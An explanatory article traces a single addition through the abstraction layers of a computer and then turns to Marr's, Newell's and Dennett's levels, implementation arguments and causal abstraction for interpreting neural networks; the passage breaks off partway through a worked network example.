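# Levels of abstraction in computing systems, and whether high-level descriptions can be recovered from low-level mechanisms

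## How can one machine have many correct descriptions?

In computing, a level of abstraction is a way of describing a system that keeps some details and leaves out the rest. Engineers can describe the same computer as a mass of transistors, a network of logic gates, a processor that follows machine instructions, or a running program, and all of these descriptions can be correct at once. *The Knowledge Level*, a commentary on the computer scientist Allen Newell's theory of such levels, stresses that each level describes the whole system rather than one part of it.

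Designers build most of the levels in a computer as abstraction layers. An abstraction layer is a level that people can use through its interface without knowing how the level below works. The interface specifies what a user can request and what the layer returns. Abstraction layers differ from the neuroscientist David Marr's three levels, which are kinds of question about one system. For example, the sum 6 + 7 passes through all the main abstraction layers on its way from a programmer's screen to the electronics.

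### From a line of code to an instruction

Suppose a programmer working in the language C writes

`total = apples + pears;`

when `apples` holds 6 and `pears` holds 7. At this layer there are named quantities and an operation on them. The language hides where in the machine the quantities sit, and it guarantees ordinary arithmetic as long as the numbers stay within the range of their type.

A compiler, which is a program that translates code into machine instructions, turns the line into something like

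`add x12, x10, x11`

This is an instruction for RISC-V, an open instruction set that began as a research and teaching project at Berkeley. The three x's are registers, small stores inside the processor, and the instruction puts the sum of x10 and x11 into x12. In memory the instruction is itself a string of 32 bits, here with spaces for legibility:

`0000000 01011 01010 000 01100 0110011`

The second, third and fifth groups are the numbers 11, 10 and 12 in binary, which identify the registers. The other groups together select addition. The words "apples" and "pears" are gone, along with anything else the processor doesn't use.

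RISC-V's *RV32I Base Integer Instruction Set, Version 2.1* defines ADD in a couple of sentences. The processor adds the two source registers, ignores any overflow, and writes the lowest 32 bits of the result to the destination. That is all a compiler's author has to know. The definition deliberately omits the number of transistors and the arrangement of the wires. RISC-V's *Introduction* says the instruction set should be read as "the software-visible interface to a wide variety of implementations". Some of those implementations are emulators such as QEMU, which run RISC-V programs on processors of another family, so the processor carries out each ADD using instructions from its own instruction set.

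### From the adder to the transistor

A circuit inside a RISC-V chip does the addition. It is 32 columns wide, but four columns are enough for 6 + 7. Each binary column is worth twice the one to its right, so 6 is 0110 (4 + 2) and 7 is 0111 (4 + 2 + 1). The circuit starts on the right, adds the digits in each column, records one digit of the result and carries anything left over to the next column. Nisan and Schocken point out in *Boolean Arithmetic* that children learn the same method for decimal numbers.

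| Column worth | a (from 6) | b (from 7) | Carry in | Sum bit | Carry out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 8 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

From the bottom row up, the sum bits are 1101, which is 8 + 4 + 1, or 13.

Each row comes from one full adder, a circuit with three one-bit inputs and two one-bit outputs. Cafiero (2025), in *Ripple-carry Adder*, chains four of them into a four-bit adder by wiring each carry out to the next carry in and setting the first carry in to a constant 0. A designer can then use the four-bit adder without considering the chain inside it. The University of San Francisco's *Digital Design* course slides (2026) treat it as an "opaque block" and link copies of it to handle 8, 16, 32 or 64 bits.

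Within a full adder, with c for the carry in, the two outputs follow these formulas:

sum = a XOR b XOR c

carry = (a AND b) OR (c AND (a XOR b))

XOR gives 1 when its two inputs differ. *Binary Adder Tutorial* describes the same adder in words, with a sum of 1 when an odd number of the three inputs are 1 and a carry of 1 when at least two are. In the third row of the table, all three inputs are 1. There, a XOR b is 0 and 0 XOR c is 1, so the sum is 1. The carry is also 1 because a AND b is 1.

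Other formulas for the carry also work. Course slides from the University of Washington use (a AND b) OR (c AND (a OR b)). The inner brackets of the two formulas disagree when a and b are both 1, since XOR gives 0 and OR gives 1, but a AND b is then 1, so the carry is 1 either way. The San Francisco course uses a more mechanical method, with one AND gate for each of the four input combinations that produce a carry and an OR gate to combine their outputs. At least three sets of gates therefore implement the same eight-row table. The four-bit adder gives the same answers with any of them, and a person who sees only its input and output bits cannot tell which set it uses.

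One layer further down, a bit is a voltage. In the University of San Francisco example, a wire above 4.75 volts counts as 1 and a wire below 0.25 volts counts as 0, and designers make sure that signals do not stay in between. The gates are made of transistors, which act as switches. Common chips use one kind that conducts when its control wire is at 1 and another that conducts when it is at 0. The simplest gate, NOT, uses one of each. When the input is 0, one switch connects the output to the power supply, making it 1, and when the input is 1, the other connects the output to ground, making it 0. The full adder in the University of Washington slides has 28 transistors, so four of them have 112.

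Designers of adders do not have to think about those voltages, because gate designers follow a rule called the static discipline. According to MIT OpenCourseWare, the rule guarantees that if a device's inputs are stable, valid voltages, its outputs will be too, after a delay no longer than a stated maximum. A circuit built from devices that meet this guarantee also meets it, as long as every input has exactly one source and the connections do not form loops. A designer can therefore chain full adders without checking the voltages again.

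The textbook *Computer Engineering* distinguishes levels by their language. Each level has its own terms for its components, the ways of combining them and the laws of their behaviour. By that test, a full adder and a four-bit adder are on the same level because both can be described in terms of gates and bits, even though users of the four-bit adder don't see the full adders inside it. Moving from gates to transistors does change the language, because circuit theory describes voltages, which truth tables leave out, and has no term for a carry. A description of the adder in volts could therefore be physically complete without including the number 13.

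### Changing one layer and keeping the next

The chain of full adders is slow because the last column has to wait for carries from all the columns before it. Nisan and Schocken mention the usual fix, carry look-ahead, in which extra gates work out the carries in advance. A manufacturer can put such an adder into a new chip without telling programmers, because it changes nothing that the manual defines. Every old program still runs, and runs faster.

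IBM built a product line on this separation. Amdahl, Blaauw and Brooks (1964), in *Architecture of the IBM System/360*, describe six models that covered a fifty-fold range of performance and ran the same programs, bit for bit. The smallest moved data 8 bits at a time and the largest 64, so the smallest needed several passes for an addition that the largest did in one. The programmer's registers were part of main memory in the smallest model and transistor circuits in the largest. Amdahl and colleagues remark that the programmer and the engineer may each see registers and counters "that to the other are not at all real entities". They add that the two views still coincided in the computers of the 1950s, so designers had to invent the separation.

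IBM's guarantee covered only valid programs whose logic did not depend implicitly on how long things took. A program that relied on a certain operation finishing first, without checking that it had, could behave differently on a faster model, and a program that broke the manual's rules could do anything. An interface can hardly hide the speed of the hardware, so IBM left speed out of the guarantee.

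Sometimes a lower layer breaks a guarantee that the designers did make. Programmers call an abstraction leaky when details from below show through it, and Rowhammer is a severe case. Main memory stores each bit as an electric charge in a cell, and the cells are packed into rows. Software relies on a memory location keeping its value until an instruction writes to it. On many memory chips, a program can break this guarantee by rapidly reading the same rows many thousands of times, even though its instructions are all allowed. The electrical disturbance makes charge leak from cells in neighbouring rows, which flips bits there. Attackers have used this effect to alter memory they had no permission to write to, and so to take control of the operating system. An engineer has to look at the charge in the cells to explain the flipped bits, because the program's instructions don't account for them.

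### Thirteen or minus three

Leaks are faults and fairly rare, but a more common gap between levels appears even when every part works correctly. The four output wires in the example carry 1101, which can be read as 13 or in other ways.

Computers also have to store negative numbers, and almost all of them use a scheme called two's complement. In four bits, the leftmost column then counts as −8 instead of 8, so 1101 is −8 + 4 + 1, or −3. Nisan and Schocken give this value in their table of four-bit codes, which runs from −8 to 7. They use an equivalent definition, in which the code for −x is the ordinary code for 2ⁿ − x, where n is the number of bits. The four-bit code for −3 is therefore the ordinary code for 16 − 3, or 13, because numbers that differ by 16 have the same four-bit code.

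Designers chose two's complement because the same adder works for signed and unsigned numbers. Nisan and Schocken work through (−2) + (−3), which is 1110 + 1101. The adder drops the fifth bit and outputs 1011, the code for −5. Someone who reads the same bits as unsigned numbers sees 14 + 13 = 11, which is wrong by 16. For 6 + 7, the unsigned reading gives the correct answer, 13, but the signed reading gives −3. Nisan and Schocken's slides include a similar example, 7 + 1 = −8. The adder follows the same formulas every time, so whether it has made an error depends on whether someone reads the bits as signed or unsigned, and nothing in the adder determines that.

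A 32-bit register is large enough that 6 + 7 is 13 whether the bits are read as an unsigned or a two's complement integer. The two readings differ only for patterns that begin with a 1. For example, thirty-two ones represent 4,294,967,295 if unsigned and −1 in two's complement.

Even if the adder does not determine how to read a bit pattern, something else may. The RISC-V manual describes registers as holding values that various instructions interpret as signed numbers, unsigned numbers or collections of yes-or-no flags. RISC-V has one ADD instruction for both kinds of number, but two instructions for "less than", one signed and one unsigned. In a four-bit version of the machine, the signed comparison would find 1101 less than 0110, because −3 is less than 6. The unsigned comparison would find it greater, because 13 is greater than 6. The compiler chooses between the two instructions according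 to the type the programmer declared.

Checks for overflow leave similar traces. Intel's processor documentation gives a test for signed numbers, which looks for two positives with a negative sum or two negatives with a positive sum. RISC-V hardware ignores overflow, so a program needs one extra instruction after the addition for an unsigned check and three for a general signed check. Someone with only the machine code can therefore often tell how the programmer meant a number from what the program later does with it. But if the program only adds the number and stores it, the code may not show how the number was meant.

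An operation can have different names at different levels. The arithmetic unit that Nisan and Schocken design has no circuit for subtraction. To compute x − y, it flips every bit of x, adds y, and flips every bit of the result. For 7 − 6, it flips 0111 to get 1000, adds 0110 to get 1110, and flips that to get 0001, which is 1. An engineer measuring the adder during this operation would correctly record 8 + 6 = 14, and the programmer would correctly describe the whole operation as 7 − 6 = 1.

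### Programs that nobody wrote

In all these cases, someone could settle the matter by asking the designer or reading the manual. That isn't possible with artificial neural networks, the technology behind current AI systems.

A neural network is a long calculation made up of many small, similar steps, carried out by units arranged in successive layers. These layers are stages of one calculation, each taking its input from earlier ones, rather than abstraction layers. In a simple network, a unit multiplies each number from the previous layer by a weight, adds up the products and a constant offset (also counted as a weight), and applies a simple function to the total. A common choice is to replace negative totals with zero. The result, called the unit's activation, goes on to the next layer. Activations change with the input, but the weights stay the same whenever the network runs.

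A person can choose the weights by hand. For instance, two units and an output can compute the carry of a full adder. The first unit has a weight of 1 on each of the inputs a, b and c, and an offset of −1. The second is the same except that its offset is −2. Both units replace negative totals with zero, and the output is the first unit's activation minus the second's.

| Inputs equal to 1 | First unit | Second unit | Output (carry) |
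|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

The output is 1 exactly when at least two inputs are 1, so this is another way to build the carry, designed without logic gates. Whoever constructed these weights can explain each one. Other weights also work. For example, doubling all the first unit's weights, including its offset, and halving the weight from that unit to the output leaves every answer the same.

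People who build useful networks rarely choose the weights this way. They use training to find them, and the results are called learned weights. Training usually begins with random weights. A program runs the network on an example, measures how far the output is from the desired one, works out whether slightly increasing or decreasing each weight would shrink the error, and moves each weight a little in that direction. It repeats this with more examples, for as many rounds as the developers' budget allows. A large language model, the kind of network behind chatbots, has billions of weights. Its examples are mostly pieces of text, and its first task is to predict what comes next. Even the small network above, if trained on the eight rows of the carry table, could end up with weights that look nothing like 1, −1 and −2 and still give the right answers.

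The software that runs such a network is as well documented as any other. Programmers wrote the code that multiplies and adds, the instruction set has a manual, and the chip's designers have plans down to the transistor. Every abstraction layer that 6 + 7 passed through has a document, and usually a person who can explain it, but no document describes the procedure that training put into the weights. Anyone with the file can read every weight exactly, and the developers can say exactly what training program produced them, but even they cannot look up what the weights do together, because nobody wrote that down.

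Translating a high-level description into a lower-level one is routine. Compilers automatically translate programs into machine instructions, and chip design software turns circuit descriptions into gates and wires. The question here is whether anyone can do the reverse and recover, from the wires, instructions or weights, the kind of description a designer would have written, even when there was no designer.

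## What are Marr's three levels, and how do they differ from the layers of a computer?

Neuroscientists faced this problem long before anyone trained large networks, since nobody designed the brain either. In the 1950s and 1960s they found cells in the visual system that respond to edges, and later ones that respond to the shape of a hand. David Marr, who moved from brain research to MIT's Artificial Intelligence Laboratory in the 1970s, came to doubt that such discoveries explained much. In his book *Vision* (1982), he imagines that someone finds a "grandmother cell", which fires only when a person sees their grandmother. The discoverer would not know why the cell is there or how the brain builds it from simpler cells. Nor could they use the discovery to write a program that recognises people.

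Marr proposed that a full explanation of a system has to answer questions at three levels. The computational level concerns what the system computes and why. The algorithmic level concerns the representation and procedure it uses to do so. The implementation level concerns its physical parts.

### The cash register

Marr's example is a supermarket cash register. What it computes is addition, which turns a pair of numbers such as 3 and 4 into a single number, 7. To explain why it adds, and doesn't for instance multiply, Marr lists rules that shoppers expect a bill to follow:

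- Buying nothing costs nothing, and buying nothing along with something costs the same as the something.
- The order in which the goods reach the cashier makes no difference.
- Splitting the goods into two piles and paying for each pile separately makes no difference.
- Buying an item and then returning it for a refund costs nothing overall.

Multiplication fails the first rule, because putting "nothing" through the till would reduce the whole bill to zero. Marr calls it a theorem that these rules define addition, which is slightly too strong. A four-bit adder that drops the fifth bit also obeys all four rules, yet it gives a total of 0 for two items priced at 9 and 7. If prices are whole numbers, a fifth rule excludes such cases by requiring that swapping an item for a more expensive one always raises the total. The four-bit adder breaks this rule, since 9 + 6 gives 15 but 9 + 7 gives 0.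 Marr's main point still holds, because the whole argument is about shops and customers and refers to nothing inside the machine.

The algorithmic level includes a choice of how to write the numbers. Thirty-seven is 37 in Arabic numerals, 100101 in binary and XXXVII in Roman numerals. Each notation makes some facts easier to see than others. Powers of ten are easy to recognize in Arabic numerals, for example, and powers of two in binary. The notation also affects which procedures will work. Adding the rightmost digits first and carrying suits Arabic and binary numerals, but Roman numerals have no columns to carry between. Even for one notation there are usually several procedures, and Marr treats step-by-step and parallel procedures as different algorithms. By that standard, an adder that computes each carry in turn and one that computes the carries in advance use different algorithms for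 the same sum.

A child with a pencil may follow the same algorithm as a transistor-based cash register, but the two differ at the implementation level because their parts are quite different. Marr also gives the unusual example of W. D. Hillis and B. Silverman, who built a machine from Tinkertoys, a wooden construction set, to play noughts and crosses using a standard algorithm that cannot lose.

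Philosophers call this multiple realisability, meaning that many different mechanisms can carry out the same function or algorithm. It limits inference downwards, since no one can work out a machine's algorithm just from knowing that it adds, or tell from the algorithm whether the parts are wood or silicon. But it does not in itself prevent inference upwards. Engineers can build the carry of a full adder from at least three different sets of gates, and anyone with the diagram of one of them can still work out the eight-row table it implements.

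*From Understanding Computation to Understanding Neural Circuitry* (Marr and Poggio, 1976) describes four "nearly independent" levels rather than three. A few months later, *From Computational Theory to Psychology and Neurophysiology* (Marr, 1976) gave examples of each: components such as transistors and neurons, mechanisms such as adders and memories, algorithms, and the theory of the overall computation. Poggio later recalled that the two had begun with cells and circuits, algorithms, and behaviour, and that Marr insisted on replacing behaviour with computation. This was a substantial change because a record of behaviour describes what a system does but doesn't explain why that is the right thing to do. *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (Griffiths, Lake and colleagues, 2025) applies Marr's levels to artificial neural networks.

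### Three questions at every layer

The adders in the 1976 list show how easy it is to confuse Marr's levels with the layers of a machine. Designers make layers by combining gates into full adders, and full adders into wider adders. Bechtel and Shagrir (2015), in *The Non-Redundant Contributions of Marr's Three Levels of Analysis*, call levels like these, in which parts make up wholes, levels of organisation. Marr's levels are levels of analysis. His three questions all concern the same thing at the same size, and an algorithm is not a larger object made of implementations.

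One can therefore ask all three questions about any layer. The table applies them to a full adder and to a whole program that looks up prices for a shop's till.

| Question | Full adder | Price look-up program |
|---|---|---|
| What does it compute, and why? | The number of 1s among its three inputs, because adding a column means combining two digits and a carry | The price that goes with a barcode, because the till has to charge what the shop has decided |
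| By what procedure? | It represents the count as two binary digits and finds them with XOR, AND and OR | It keeps the products in barcode order and repeatedly discards the half of the list that cannot contain the right one |
| In what parts? | 28 transistors, with two ranges of voltage | The instructions and memory of a particular processor |

The answers in the middle row could change while those in the top row stayed the same. For example, the program could read its list from the beginning instead of repeatedly halving it. For 1,000 products, that takes up to 1,000 comparisons, whereas halving takes at most ten.

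The two columns are also connected. Each comparison in the look-up is a machine instruction, so a programmer would mention it when asked about parts. A chip designer starts from the same instruction and asks what it computes, by what procedure, and in which transistors. *Competence, Computation, and Mechanistic Levels*, a post on a philosophy blog, makes a similar point about the brain, which contains systems made of areas, areas made of networks, and networks made of neurons. At any of these levels, one can ask what something does and how it is implemented. Implementation is therefore a relation between two descriptions, and it isn't tied to any one layer of the machine.

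Answering the "why" in the top row usually requires looking outside the system. For example, you can see that a full adder is there to add one column of a longer sum only by looking at the circuit around it. Bechtel and Shagrir complain that most commentators on Marr overlook this half of the computational level and treat the level as only a statement of inputs and outputs. They also place the fact that an adding machine's inputs stand for numbers at the computational level, and the numeral system at the algorithmic level. So if one person reads the output 1101 as 13 and another reads it as −3, they agree that the circuit adds numbers but disagree about how it represents them.

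### Newell's knowledge level

Allen Newell's hierarchy is much closer to the layers of a computer. In a 1980 lecture, also called *The Knowledge Level*, he goes up from devices to circuits, logic and programs, and gives each level its own medium: electrons, voltages, bits and symbols. He insists that these levels are more than convenient ways of leaving out detail. Any object can be described by its mass alone, but not every electronic circuit can be described as a system of logic gates. The voltages in an analogue amplifier, for example, vary smoothly and do not correspond to 0s and 1s. An adder has a logic level because its designers kept the voltages out of the middle range. On Newell's view, a search for a higher level can fail because the system does not have one, however good the methods are.

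Newell adds the knowledge level above programs. At this level, the system is an agent with a body, goals and knowledge, and its behaviour follows the principle of rationality: if the agent knows that one of its actions will lead to one of its goals, it will select that action. People use this level constantly. For example, someone who says "he'll fix it, he knows about cars" predicts what the mechanic will do without a theory of his brain.

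Such predictions have limits, which Newell illustrates with Frank Stockton's story *The Lady, or the Tiger?* A man has to open one of two doors. Behind one is a tiger, and behind the other is a woman he will then marry. The princess who loves him knows which is which and signals a door. He opens it, but the story ends without revealing what was behind it. A complete list of what the princess knows and wants would not settle which door she chose, because she wants him alive but does not want him to marry her rival. Newell calls the knowledge level radically incomplete because whole ranges of behaviour can be explained only by the program underneath.

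Newell's knowledge level resembles Marr's computational level in that both leave out procedures. But the knowledge level is an additional layer in a hierarchy, and only some systems reach it. Marr's question of what a system computes and why applies even to a full adder, which has no goals or knowledge.

### Dennett's test for a real pattern

The philosopher Daniel Dennett made a similar division, but in terms of stances an observer can take. An observer who takes the physical stance predicts a system's behavior from its physical state and the laws of physics. One who takes the design stance assumes the system will work as designed. One who takes the intentional stance treats it as an agent and asks what it would do given its beliefs and goals. Newell thought the intentional stance and the knowledge level covered the same class of systems. But he noted that Dennett treated the levels as dependent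 on the observer, whereas Newell held that they really exist.

Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, tries to find a position in between. His main example is John Conway's Game of Life, played on a grid of cells that are each on or off. At each step, a cell with exactly two of its eight neighbours on stays as it is, a cell with exactly three turns on or stays on, and every other cell turns off or stays off. These rules are the grid's entire physics, and applying them cell by cell predicts its future perfectly.

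A glider, a group of five cells, reappears one square further along the diagonal after four ticks. Someone who knows this can take the design stance and predict more quickly where a glider will be, without checking each cell. The prediction is slightly risky, because stray cells can break up the glider. One could in principle build a general-purpose computer from gliders and similar objects, using about ten trillion cells, and have it play chess. An observer who realised it was playing chess could take the intentional stance and predict the next pattern of gliders by thinking of a good move, instead of working out trillions of cells over hundreds of thousands of ticks.

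Dennett counts a pattern as real if it allows a description of the data that is shorter than a list of every element. He prints a frame of 900 dots, in which runs of ten black dots alternate with runs of ten white ones, and then adds noise. Listing every dot takes 900 bits. If only nine dots are wrong, a shorter description gives the rule and the positions of the nine exceptions. The rule is short, and the positions take about 90 bits, ten for each. The saving shrinks as the noise increases. With a quarter of the dots flipped at random, even an efficient code needs about 730 bits. If half of them are flipped, no code saves anything over the full list, so there is no pattern by Dennett's criterion.

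This test allows several real patterns in the same data. Dennett imagines two gamblers who bet on the next dot. Jones uses a simple rule and accepts many errors, while Brown uses a complicated rule that makes few. Both get rich, and Dennett sees no reason to call either wrong. He also doesn't require anything inside the system to match the pattern. The philosopher Jerry Fodor held that beliefs are real only if the brain contains structures that correspond to them. Dennett replies that many small processes can together produce an orderly result without any orderly process behind it.

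A pattern can be real by Dennett's test, and very useful for prediction, but reveal little about how the parts produce it. That is a serious limitation for anyone who hopes to recover an algorithm. *Really Real Patterns* (2022) proposes a stricter criterion, based on how hard it is to interpret the physical system faithfully as having the pattern. If the system has the pattern in full, a short program should be enough to interpret it that way.

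### Which level should come first?

Marr thought it best to start at the top level, because an algorithm is easier to understand from the problem it solves than from the hardware that runs it. He compared studying perception through neurons alone to studying bird flight through feathers alone. Feathers and wings only make sense to someone who understands aerodynamics. In his 1976 paper, Marr had already called the top level the most neglected and the most important.

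The control of eye movements illustrates this approach. As Bechtel and Shagrir recount, experiments had found a network in the brainstem that receives signals for the eye's velocity and sends out signals for its position. A change in position is velocity added up over time, so an eye that turns at 20 degrees per second for half a second ends up 10 degrees further round. From this, theorists quickly inferred that the network performs integration, the mathematical operation that does such adding up. The relationship between velocity and position also let them explain why no other operation would point the eye in the right direction, without knowing how the network was wired.

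They did need the recordings, though, because someone first had to find out that the signals stood for velocity and position. Bechtel and Shagrir think Marr was too optimistic about how often the surroundings make a system's task obvious. Knowing that an unfamiliar calculator adds makes it easier to work out how it operates, but someone has to discover that first.

A second difficulty is that the parts limit which algorithms are possible. Marr accepted this and gave the example of the Fourier transform, which splits a signal into waves of different frequencies. An engineer with digital memory, adders and multipliers will compute it with a step-by-step method called the fast Fourier transform, while one with a laser and photographic plates will use an optical method that works in parallel. A theorist who reasons only from the task could therefore choose an algorithm that the parts cannot carry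 out. The parts can even alter what is computed. A four-bit adder gives 0 for 9 + 7 because it has only four output wires, and a theorist could not predict that by thinking only about shopping.

The psychologist Bradley Love argues more generally, in *The Algorithmic Level Is the Bridge Between Computation and Brain* (2015), that theories at the computational level have too little to constrain them. He is criticizing a popular later version of that level, in which researchers work out the best possible solution to a task, usually with probability theory, and assume that people come close to it. If people behave differently, the theorist can revise the assumptions about the task until the behaviour counts as optimal. These theories also tend to leave out the constraints that existing bodies and limited time and energy place on evolution.

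Love does not think starting at the bottom works either. He imagines a scanner that records the state of every neuron at every moment, and points out that no one could learn from its data alone how to teach a class or treat depression. Other researchers later tried a comparable exercise on a microprocessor. Love recommends starting in the middle, with models of the algorithm, and testing them against evidence from the levels above and below.

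His best example concerns how people learn categories. In one family of models, a person compares each new item with a prototype, a kind of average of the category. In another, the person compares it with remembered examples. Psychologists had argued about the two for decades because both fitted people's choices in a classic experiment very well. Love and two colleagues then recorded brain activity during the task and found that they could use it to predict the internal changes of the model with remembered examples better than those of the prototype model.

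This is good but limited evidence that looking inside can distinguish between algorithms when behaviour can't. The study compared two models that psychologists had already thought of, on one task, and assumed that the right model's internal states would show up in brain activity that a scanner can measure. The method also can't be used without candidate algorithms to compare.

Because work like this mixes evidence about algorithms with evidence about brains, Love suggests that Marr's levels may have outlived their usefulness, although he grants that they help researchers be clear about what they are contributing. His suggestion seems to go too far, because evidence from one level can help answer a question at another without making the two questions the same. Bechtel and Shagrir argue roughly this. They agree that findings at each level narrow the search at the others, but they deny that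 a complete account of the parts would make the other levels unnecessary.

One of their examples is a pair of components, found in many cells, that each suppress the other. In computer models, this arrangement acts as a switch over a broad range of conditions. It takes a strong input to turn on, and then stays on until the input has fallen much lower. The result holds whatever the two components are made of. A biologist with a perfect list of the molecules in one cell could simulate that cell and watch it switch, but would not learn from the simulation why a cell with different molecules behaves the same way. However, not every pair of components that suppress each other meets the conditions for a switch, so a biologist who suspects that a particular cell contains one still has to examine its parts.

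## When does a mechanism count as carrying out a given algorithm, and can it carry out several?

Examining the parts helps only if there is a standard for what they have to do. The simplest standard is a mapping that pairs each physical state of the mechanism with a state of the program, so that the mechanism goes through its states in the order the program requires. In 1988 the philosopher Hilary Putnam argued that this standard is far too weak, because even a rock can meet it for any program. He took this as a reason to give up the theory that having a mind means running the right program.

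### The rock and the wall

Chalmers (1996) goes through the argument step by step in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* Suppose a machine alternates between two states, A and B, and someone watches a rock from 12:00 to 12:07. The rock is never in the same physical state twice, because radiation and gravity from its surroundings keep altering it slightly. The observer can therefore give the rock's states during each minute a separate name, s1 to s7. If "a" means s1, s3, s5 or s7, and "b" means s2, s4 or s6, the rock goes through a, b, a, b, a, b, a, just as the machine goes through A, B, A, B, A, B, A.

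The same method works for any program that runs without further input, given enough time intervals. As Shagrir notes, John Searle similarly claimed that a wall has so many moving molecules that some pattern in their movements matches the steps of a word processor. In both cases the match comes entirely from the mapping, and nobody could write the mapping down without first working out the program's steps some other way.

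Chalmers objects that a program specifies what would happen in other circumstances, as well as what happens in one run. If a rock state counts as "a", the rock would have to go on to "b" however it reached that state. But a gust of wind at 12:03 could have put the rock into a state that is not on the list. The machine may also have rules that this run never uses, such as going from C to D, and Putnam's mapping pairs no state of the rock with C. Similarly, a device that outputs 13 when given 6 and 7 is not an adder unless it would have output 12 when given 6 and 6.

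Bishop (2002), in *Counterfactuals cannot count*, defends the weaker claim that, over a limited time, every such object goes through the sequence of states recorded in one run. That may matter for theories of consciousness, but it matters much less to someone trying to understand a machine, who usually wants to know what it will do with other inputs.

Chalmers then shows that his own objection isn't enough. Suppose the rock contains a clock, a part that reliably goes through a long series of states, and a dial, a part that stays where it is set. With the dial at 1, the successive clock states stand for the program's usual run. If that run never reaches state C, the first clock state with the dial at 2 can stand for C, and the following clock states for whatever comes after C. Every state of the program now has a physical counterpart, and every transition is reliable. So any object with a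 clock and a dial runs every program that takes no input. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) attributes the general difficulty to the freedom to group physical states in any way.

Chalmers's solution is to describe a program's state as a list of separate components, like the contents of memory cells. He calls the result a combinatorial state automaton and, as Shagrir explains, thinks the brain is more likely to implement one of these than the simple machines in Putnam's proof. Each component must correspond to its own part of the physical system, and the parts must affect one another as the program specifies. A four-bit adder meets both requirements because each column's carry has its own wire, and changing the voltage there changes the next column. A clock and a dial do not have enough parts connected in the right way.

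Brown objects in *Combinatorial-State Automata and Models of Computation* that these automata can do any computation in a single step and do not show algorithms clearly. The objection is fair, but later theories keep the requirement of matching parts and state it more precisely.

### One gate, two names

A mechanism with the right parts can still have more than one description. Shagrir's *On Egan's Conception of Computation* discusses a gate that is an AND gate or an OR gate depending on which voltage counts as 1. The table shows such a gate, whose output is high only when both inputs are high.

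| Inputs | Output | If high is 1 | If high is 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| low, low | low | 0, 0 gives 0 | 1, 1 gives 1 |
| low, high | low | 0, 1 gives 0 | 1, 0 gives 1 |
| high, low | low | 1, 0 gives 0 | 0, 1 gives 1 |
| high, high | high | 1, 1 gives 1 | 0, 0 gives 0 |

The third column is the table for AND, and the fourth is the table for OR.

If we swap the labels 0 and 1 in the four-bit adder, the wires that carried 6, 7 and 13 now carry 9, 8 and 2. Each full adder is still a full adder, although its AND gates now count as OR gates and vice versa. But the constant 0 that the designer fed into the first column now counts as a 1, so the circuit computes 9 + 8 + 1 = 18 and drops the 16, leaving 2. Someone who found the chip without its manual could correctly say either that it adds two numbers or that it adds two numbers plus 1.

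Shagrir distinguishes this kind of relabelling from grouping the physical states differently. A device might use three voltages, with an output that is high if both inputs are high, low if both are low, and medium otherwise. It is an AND gate if medium and low both count as 0, and an OR gate if medium and high both count as 1.

The philosopher Frances Egan replies, in *Author's Reply to Oron Shagrir*, that the device's causal organisation determines what it computes, and that calling it AND or OR is an interpretation that does not explain its behaviour. This is convincing when the descriptions differ only in their labels, because each translates perfectly into the other and both imply the same voltages. It is less convincing for the three-voltage device, where each description leaves out a distinction that the other keeps, so neither can be derived from the other.

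### Causal abstraction

Researchers who study neural networks now mostly use causal abstraction to state the requirement that parts match. A simpler model is a causal abstraction of a more detailed one if changing something in the detailed model has the same effects as making the matching change in the simpler one. In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) propose this as an account of what it is to carry out an algorithm.

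A causal model consists of variables, the values each can take, and a rule for working out each variable from others. Geiger and colleagues take their main example from a task that psychologists give to children and animals. The participant sees two pairs of objects and must answer yes if the objects match in both pairs or in neither, and no if they match in only one. People and chimpanzees can learn this, but pigeons have not been able to.

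An obvious algorithm has four inputs, A1 to A4, and three further variables:

- B1 is 1 if A1 and A2 are the same, and 0 otherwise.
- B2 is 1 if A3 and A4 are the same, and 0 otherwise.
- C, the answer, is 1 if B1 and B2 are equal, and 0 otherwise.

An intervention sets a variable to a chosen value, overriding its usual rule, and leaves the other rules unchanged. For instance, if B2 is set to 1, A3 and A4 no longer affect C, which then depends only on the first pair.

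Let L be the low-level model, such as a neural network, and H the high-level model, such as this algorithm. The central condition is then

τ(Run(L_i)) = Run(H_ω(i))

Here, i is an intervention on the low-level model, and L_i is the model with that intervention applied. Run computes the values of all the variables. The map τ translates a complete low-level state into a high-level one, and ω translates a low-level intervention into a high-level one. On the left, an experimenter changes something in the network, runs it and translates the result. On the right, the experimenter translates the change, applies the translated change to the algorithm and runs the algorithm. The two results must agree for every intervention that ω covers.

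This condition alone does not specify what form the maps may take. In a constructive abstraction, each high-level variable has its own group of low-level variables, and the groups do not overlap. A separate map for each group takes the values of the variables in that group and gives the value of the high-level variable. Together, these maps determine τ and ω. Some low-level variables may belong to no group.

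In practice, researchers use interchange interventions, because most of the values an experimenter could give the activations in a group would correspond to nothing in the algorithm. They run the network on one input, called the source, and record the group's activations. They then run it on another input, called the base, but replace the group's activations with the recorded ones. Finally, they make the corresponding replacement in the algorithm and compare the outputs. The interchange intervention accuracy is the proportion of replacements for which the outputs agree.

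### A network small enough to check

Geiger and colleagues give a network with constructed weights for the two-pairs task. It has four inputs, two layers of four units each and one output, and every unit replaces negative totals with zero. The units in the first layer compute

x1 − x2, x2 − x1, x3 − x4 and x4 − x3.

If x1 and x2 are equal, the first two units are both 0. Otherwise one of them holds the size of the difference and the other is 0, so their sum is always the difference between the first two objects, ignoring its sign. Call this p, and call the corresponding sum for the second pair q. The second layer computes

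p − q, q − p, p and q.

The output sums these units, weighting the first two by 1 and the last two by −0.99. Since one of the first two is always 0, the total is |p − q| − 0.99(p + q). An output of 0 means yes, and anything higher means no.

| Objects | p | q | Gap | Total before replacing negatives | Output | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 and 1, 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | yes |
| 0, 0 and 0, 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 | no |
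| 0, 1 and 1, 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 | no |
| 0, 1 and 0, 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | −1.98 | 0 | yes |

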